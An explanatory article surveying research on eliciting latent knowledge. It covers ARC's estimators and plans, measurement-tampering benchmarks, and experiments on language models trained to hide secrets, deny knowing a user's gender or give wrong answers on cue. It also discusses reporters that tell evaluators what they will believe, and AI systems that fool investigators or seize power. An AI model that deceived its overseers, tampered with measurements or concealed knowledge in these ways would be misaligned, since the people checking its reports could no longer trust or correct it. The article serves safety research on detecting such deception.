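ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the difference with prime factors. Each number below 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, the total is 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator with no reason to expect a pattern counts the unchecked numbers as zero on average, and gives 40/2³⁰,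 or about 0.00000004. The second estimate is much closer to the true average, because the +1s and −1s very nearly balance.

The same caution matters for a model that may be deceiving its testers. If the model behaves well on 1,000 tests, sampling suggests that it will keep doing so, while a mechanistic estimator would need a reason from inside the model to predict that.

ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. In the current version, the estimator therefore has to answer a random question from a large set, and the same explanation must work for every question in the set. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, which is too short to hold every answer.

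During 2025 ARC found an estimator that matches sampling for a geometric problem. Given a set of random planes through the centre of a sphere and a chosen side of each, the problem is to estimate what fraction of the sphere lies on the chosen side of all of them. ARC extended the method to some other problems with random structure. It also developed an estimator for simple layered networks with random parameters, which starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. In experiments this estimator was competitive with sampling, and by 2026 ARC reported that it was more efficient. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have since launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve on it.

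These results apply to networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything and so have no latent knowledge to elicit. For trained networks, ARC reported only partial progress in 2025, on two-layer networks in which training had changed just the second layer.

### How far the plan had got by 2026

ARC now hopes to build explanations while a model trains, partly because of the scrambling that defeated some contest entries. If the reasoning in a finished network can be hidden as thoroughly as cryptographers think a scrambled program's can, nobody will find it by studying the parameters. An algorithm that tracked training could record each new structure as gradient descent added it.

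This might take as much computation as the training itself, which would double the cost of a model. ARC considers that a small price for avoiding a catastrophe, but in 2022 it had hoped that training an honest reporter would add perhaps 10%. It has therefore relaxed one of the requirements that made ELK so hard.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to ELK, has stalled. The ARC researcher who wrote the 2026 overview, speaking for himself, said it was "mostly on the back burner" and that he couldn't begin to describe how it would work. Nobody had turned it into a precise conjecture. He thought the most neglected question was what to align a model to, including how to reward it for making the world good rather than for making its user think it is good.

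In the comments on his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explained what developers might achieve with estimates alone. They could ask how likely it is that something would look terribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to seize power, even though the explanation never mentions "trying", but it wouldn't jump if the model could fool the investigators as well. Developers could also ask what they would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated thoroughly, which Christiano thought would achieve most of what they want. He admitted that this was still far from bulletproof, and that eventually someone would have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, which is the same problem as in the hacked camera example.

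One commenter objected that alignment may not be something one can find in a network. Whether an action serves a person's intentions depends on the person, the circumstances and the effects on others, and a complete account of the network's calculations doesn't show which of these matter. This is a serious objection to any claim that explanations would solve alignment on their own. It matters less for ELK, which ARC had deliberately limited to plain questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

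ARC can't yet explain even very small trained networks to its own standard. Its test cases include networks that pick out the second-largest number in a list, one of which has 432 parameters. Christiano said explaining them would be a huge milestone.

### Who runs ARC now?

ARC also housed a team led by Beth Barnes that tested language models such as GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. The team worked separately from the theorists and shared an organisation with them mainly for convenience. It later became independent as METR. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation.

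Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano still spends one day a week at the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as the best backup plan. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than a 50% chance.

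Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. His 50% estimate from 2021 was for a separate question, whether a worst-case solution to ELK exists, regardless of whether ARC finds it in time. He estimates that a few more years of ARC's work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

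## What have experiments on trained models shown?

Anyone who had to deal with a powerful AI system at short notice would have to choose among the proposals that ARC had rejected. Christiano and colleagues described how they would choose.

### Train several reporters

One proposal is to train many reporters for the same predictor and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. The reporters would differ in their penalties, training data, architecture and optimization algorithm. A single honest reporter could then block a plan, unlike in the contest entries that kept only reporters that agreed with each other.

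The rule depends on how reporters are likely to fail. If a reporter matches the labels in training and later gives false answers, it is probably reporting what people would believe, so its mistakes will be reassuring. An alarming answer that no person would have given therefore deserves attention even if only a minority of reporters give it. This no longer holds if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or simply for disagreeing.

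If ten reporters each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a hidden theft, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if each also wrongly objects to 1% of good plans, the ten together will block almost 10% of them. These hypothetical figures depend heavily on independence, because if every reporter has learned to simulate people, ten will notice no more than one does.

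Christiano and colleagues thought their methods could plausibly work in practice for ontology identification and other straightforward cases, but would almost certainly break down for models large enough to learn or optimize while they run. With more time, they would have run experiments to find out where each method works. They would still have wanted several reporters, because they weren't sure how far experimental results would carry over.

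Experimenters also need to know the right answers to score an ELK method, but in the hard case nobody can check the answer and the AI system's concepts differ from people's. Researchers have therefore hidden known answers from the method they were testing, or taught a model to conceal something the researchers already knew.

### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the effects of human error by reading a language model's activations instead of its output. They used a probe, a small model that turns another model's activations into an answer.

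Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by turning a yes-or-no question into two opposite statements, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault". The language model reads each one, and the probe gives the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second penalizes a probe that avoids contradiction by assigning both statements a probability of 50%. Training the probe doesn't require labels showing which statement is true.

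Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and their accuracy varied half as much with the wording of the prompt. They also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers. This result is the most relevant to ELK, because a probe that merely copied the model's output would have become wrong too.

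However, the formula gives the same loss to a probe and to its opposite, so someone still has to work out which end of the scale means "true". It also can't distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks what a person would believe. After an undetected robbery, the second kind gives "the diamond is in the vault" a probability of 1 and its opposite a probability of 0, for a loss of zero.

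The probe can also reach a loss of zero without tracking anyone's beliefs. For example, it could accept the first statement and reject the second when the question mentions a river, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Any other yes-or-no property of the question would work too. Which of these probes training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) criticizes the whole approach on these grounds, arguing that such methods find prominent features, which need not be knowledge.

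The experiment by Burns and colleagues is best read as evidence that truth was often a prominent feature inside the models they studied. It tested the easier case, because the researchers could check the answers and the questions used ordinary human concepts. Researchers could still use the method on questions nobody can answer, but they couldn't then tell whether the probe had found the truth or something else.

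### Models that make mistakes on cue

Researchers can also separate a model's knowledge from its output by training it to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. They tested whether linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's activations, could still extract the right answer.

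Probes on a model's middle layers could often recover its knowledge independently of its final output, according to the summary in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a later study of a video model. This is encouraging for developers who worry that a model might represent the right answer internally but output something else.

However, the researchers knew the right answers and had planted the errors themselves. A model trained to answer wrongly when it sees a name may keep its original knowledge almost unchanged and learn only to use it differently. Experiments on such a model therefore give little evidence about whether a probe could find "the diamond is gone" in a system that has no concept of a diamond. In later experiments on quirky models by Johnston and colleagues, no anomaly detector worked everywhere, which suggests that even the easier case is not settled.

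### The diamond vault in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came closest to building ARC's vault. Its vault is a short computer program that begins with a list containing an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber then each run a few lines of code, which may remove the diamond, add decoys or alter the vault.

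Three measurements replace the camera: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already altered the vault so that the other two measurements are the same as they would be for a diamond, and all three look right even though the diamond is gone.

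The team trained a small language model, with 350 million parameters, to read such programs and predict the measurements. It had two kinds of training data:

- In 5,000 trusted programs, the measurements always match the truth, as they do when people understand everything the system is doing.
- In 20,000 harder programs, about 8,000 have an intact vault and three good measurements, while 2,000 have a robbed vault and three good measurements. Nothing in the data tells the model which is which.

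The task is to tell the 8,000 from the 2,000. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen intact vault above a randomly chosen robbed one with equally good measurements. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. A model trained only on the trusted programs may learn to predict whether all the measurements will look good, which is the human simulator's mistake.

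One of the better methods uses failed tampering. The measurements disagree in about 3,000 of the harder programs, which suggests that something has interfered with them. For example, the printed description may be "Diamond" when nothing in the vault is hard enough. The researchers trained a probe to tell these programs from the trusted ones, then applied it to programs in which every measurement looked good. They hoped that successful tampering would resemble failed tampering inside the model. Christiano helped devise this method, and ARC's later plan to look for half-finished tampering relies on a similar hope.

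Another method trains a probe to separate trusted programs from harder ones when all the measurements look good. An intact vault in a harder program may differ from the trusted examples, but a robbed one may differ more, so the probe may assign it a higher probability of coming from a harder program.

The team built three other sets of data with the same structure.

| Data | What the method must find out | Measurements | Result |
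|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories | Whether an AI in the story will really meet its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Whether a text meets a condition that would trigger three edits | Whether the edited text has the three expected features | The same probe beat the simple methods but fell well short of the best possible |
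| Computer programs | Whether a program is correct | Whether it passes its tests | No method beat the simplest ones |

The researchers also trained a probe on the true answers to set a ceiling for the other methods. They describe the vault results inconsistently, writing in one place that no method came close to this ceiling and in another that four did. The better methods clearly beat the simple ones, but it is much less clear how much of the problem they solved.

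The pattern across the four tasks is less encouraging. The methods succeeded most clearly on the vault, which Roger and colleagues consider their least realistic data, and failed on computer programs, the task closest to one developers are likely to face soon. The researchers weren't sure how to interpret this failure. The model struggled even to predict the test results, and the data contained no cases in which a failed attempt at tampering left strong evidence behind, so a method that looks for such evidence had little chance of doing well.

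This experiment reproduces half of the hard case, since the methods had to learn about tampering without anyone labelling it. The researchers knew the truth but used it only to score the methods, train the ceiling probe and decide which methods to feature in the paper. The experiment leaves out the other half, because the theft is represented in the program as the removal of an object called Diamond. People wrote those terms, so a reporter has little to translate.

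The robbers in these programs also never adapted, because Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering in advance and did not train any AI system to evade their detectors. A search that kept only plans that passed a detector would test the detector's weaknesses much more severely. The researchers expected their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases.

### Models that keep secrets

Researchers have also trained models to hide a particular fact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word never appeared in the training data. In this proof of concept, they recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

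A larger study followed, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) published as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model:

- The Taboo model hides a word such as "gold", "moon" or "flag".
- A second model obeys an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
- A third gives advice that fits the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

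A smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. Some prompts were ordinary requests, whose answers might contain a clue. Others were direct requests for the secret, which the models often refused. A refusal contains no clue, so the auditor needed an elicitation method.

The most effective methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let it finish the sentence. In another, they had it write the user's next message, reasoning that it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and the user's gender, although a random guess about gender would be right half the time.

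The researchers also tried to read secrets from the model's activations. One technique converts activations partway through the network into the words they would produce if the calculation stopped there. Another breaks activations down into features that people can describe. Both helped the auditor, but less than finishing the model's sentence did. This may be because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it.

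All the methods mostly failed when the auditor asked the Taboo model directly for its word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the researchers did better when they asked for it in another language. An earlier draft of their paper reported much better results from the Taboo model's activations. For that draft, they had trained the model only on material connected with its secret, which left unusually strong traces of the secret throughout the network. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

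This correction matters for every experiment with a planted secret, because a method may succeed by detecting how the researchers planted it. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets that arise during ordinary training may be spread more widely through a network and harder to find. Their auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, whereas the owners of the vault might not know.

These experiments test the easier case, in which the researchers knew the secrets and people could readily understand them. The success of sentence completion also shows that the model could already put its secret into words, so the auditor only had to keep it from withholding the secret. ARC's problem remains even if the predictor withholds nothing, because it may be unable to put its knowledge into words.

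Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) consider earlier testbeds inadequate. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they offer a harder one, in which a strong model withholds what it knows about flaws in code that a weaker overseer would probably miss. This is closer to the case where the overseer can't check the answer, but the experimenters know where the flaws are and programmers already have concepts for them.

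### New ways to get an answer

*MechELK* (2026) describes a three-stage method. It first locates the parts of a language model that seem to hold the relevant knowledge, then intervenes on them to check that they affect the answer and aren't merely correlated with it. Finally, it alters the activations to bring out the knowledge, without changing the model's parameters. The paper reports that the method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's own answer was wrong or evasive.

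The second stage addresses a weakness of simple probes, which may pick up a feature the model never uses. But a feature can affect a model's answer without representing the truth. In the vault example, the predictor's estimate of what a person will believe might also affect its behaviour. The 78.3% figure doesn't show how often the method would pick the feature that represents the truth over that estimate when nobody knew the answer.

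*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes an approach closer to ARC's reporter. Other researchers have trained separate models to interpret a model's activations, but this method trains a second persona within the model itself, and that persona can use the model's internal states directly. Developers might not need to build a translator, but the persona could still become a human simulator if people judge its answers during training.

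A third approach, in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it which standard applies. When the model is in use, the developers ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. They hope the model has learned enough from the range of evaluators to work out what an ideal one would want.

As with the contest entries that used a series of human judges, the model might go only slightly beyond the best evaluator it had seen. Researchers with a still better evaluator could measure how far beyond that level the model's answers remain correct, but they could not test the model against the ideal evaluator.

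### Can feedback alone produce honesty?

A theoretical result from June 2026 helps explain why experiments of this kind can't settle the matter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

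One example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its developers reward it for reporting them correctly. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, but they can't reward a correct answer because they have no measurement of sunshine. The system may be able to infer this from the other measurements.

The proof concerns "robustly capable" systems, which choose the best available behaviour however their surroundings change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check the system's answers against another weather station. A robustly capable system stops repeating the faulty reading and makes its best estimate from all its other information.

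"Best" here means whatever earns the most reward, which may not be honesty. A system that predicts which answer the evaluators will mark as correct also adapts to every change and earns at least as much reward as an honest one. A strategy that accepts any robustly capable system therefore can't rule it out.

Friedl and colleagues reach this result without any ontology mismatch. In their model, every part of the world has its own name, each question uses one of those names, and the system answers with a value. People and the system therefore start with the same set of things that can be asked about.

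The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but a training method could still produce an honest model 99% of the time. The theorem supports ARC's suspicion during the contest that better data would never be enough. It doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, such as a probe or a penalty on how the reporter works, which ARC and most of these experimenters have focused on.
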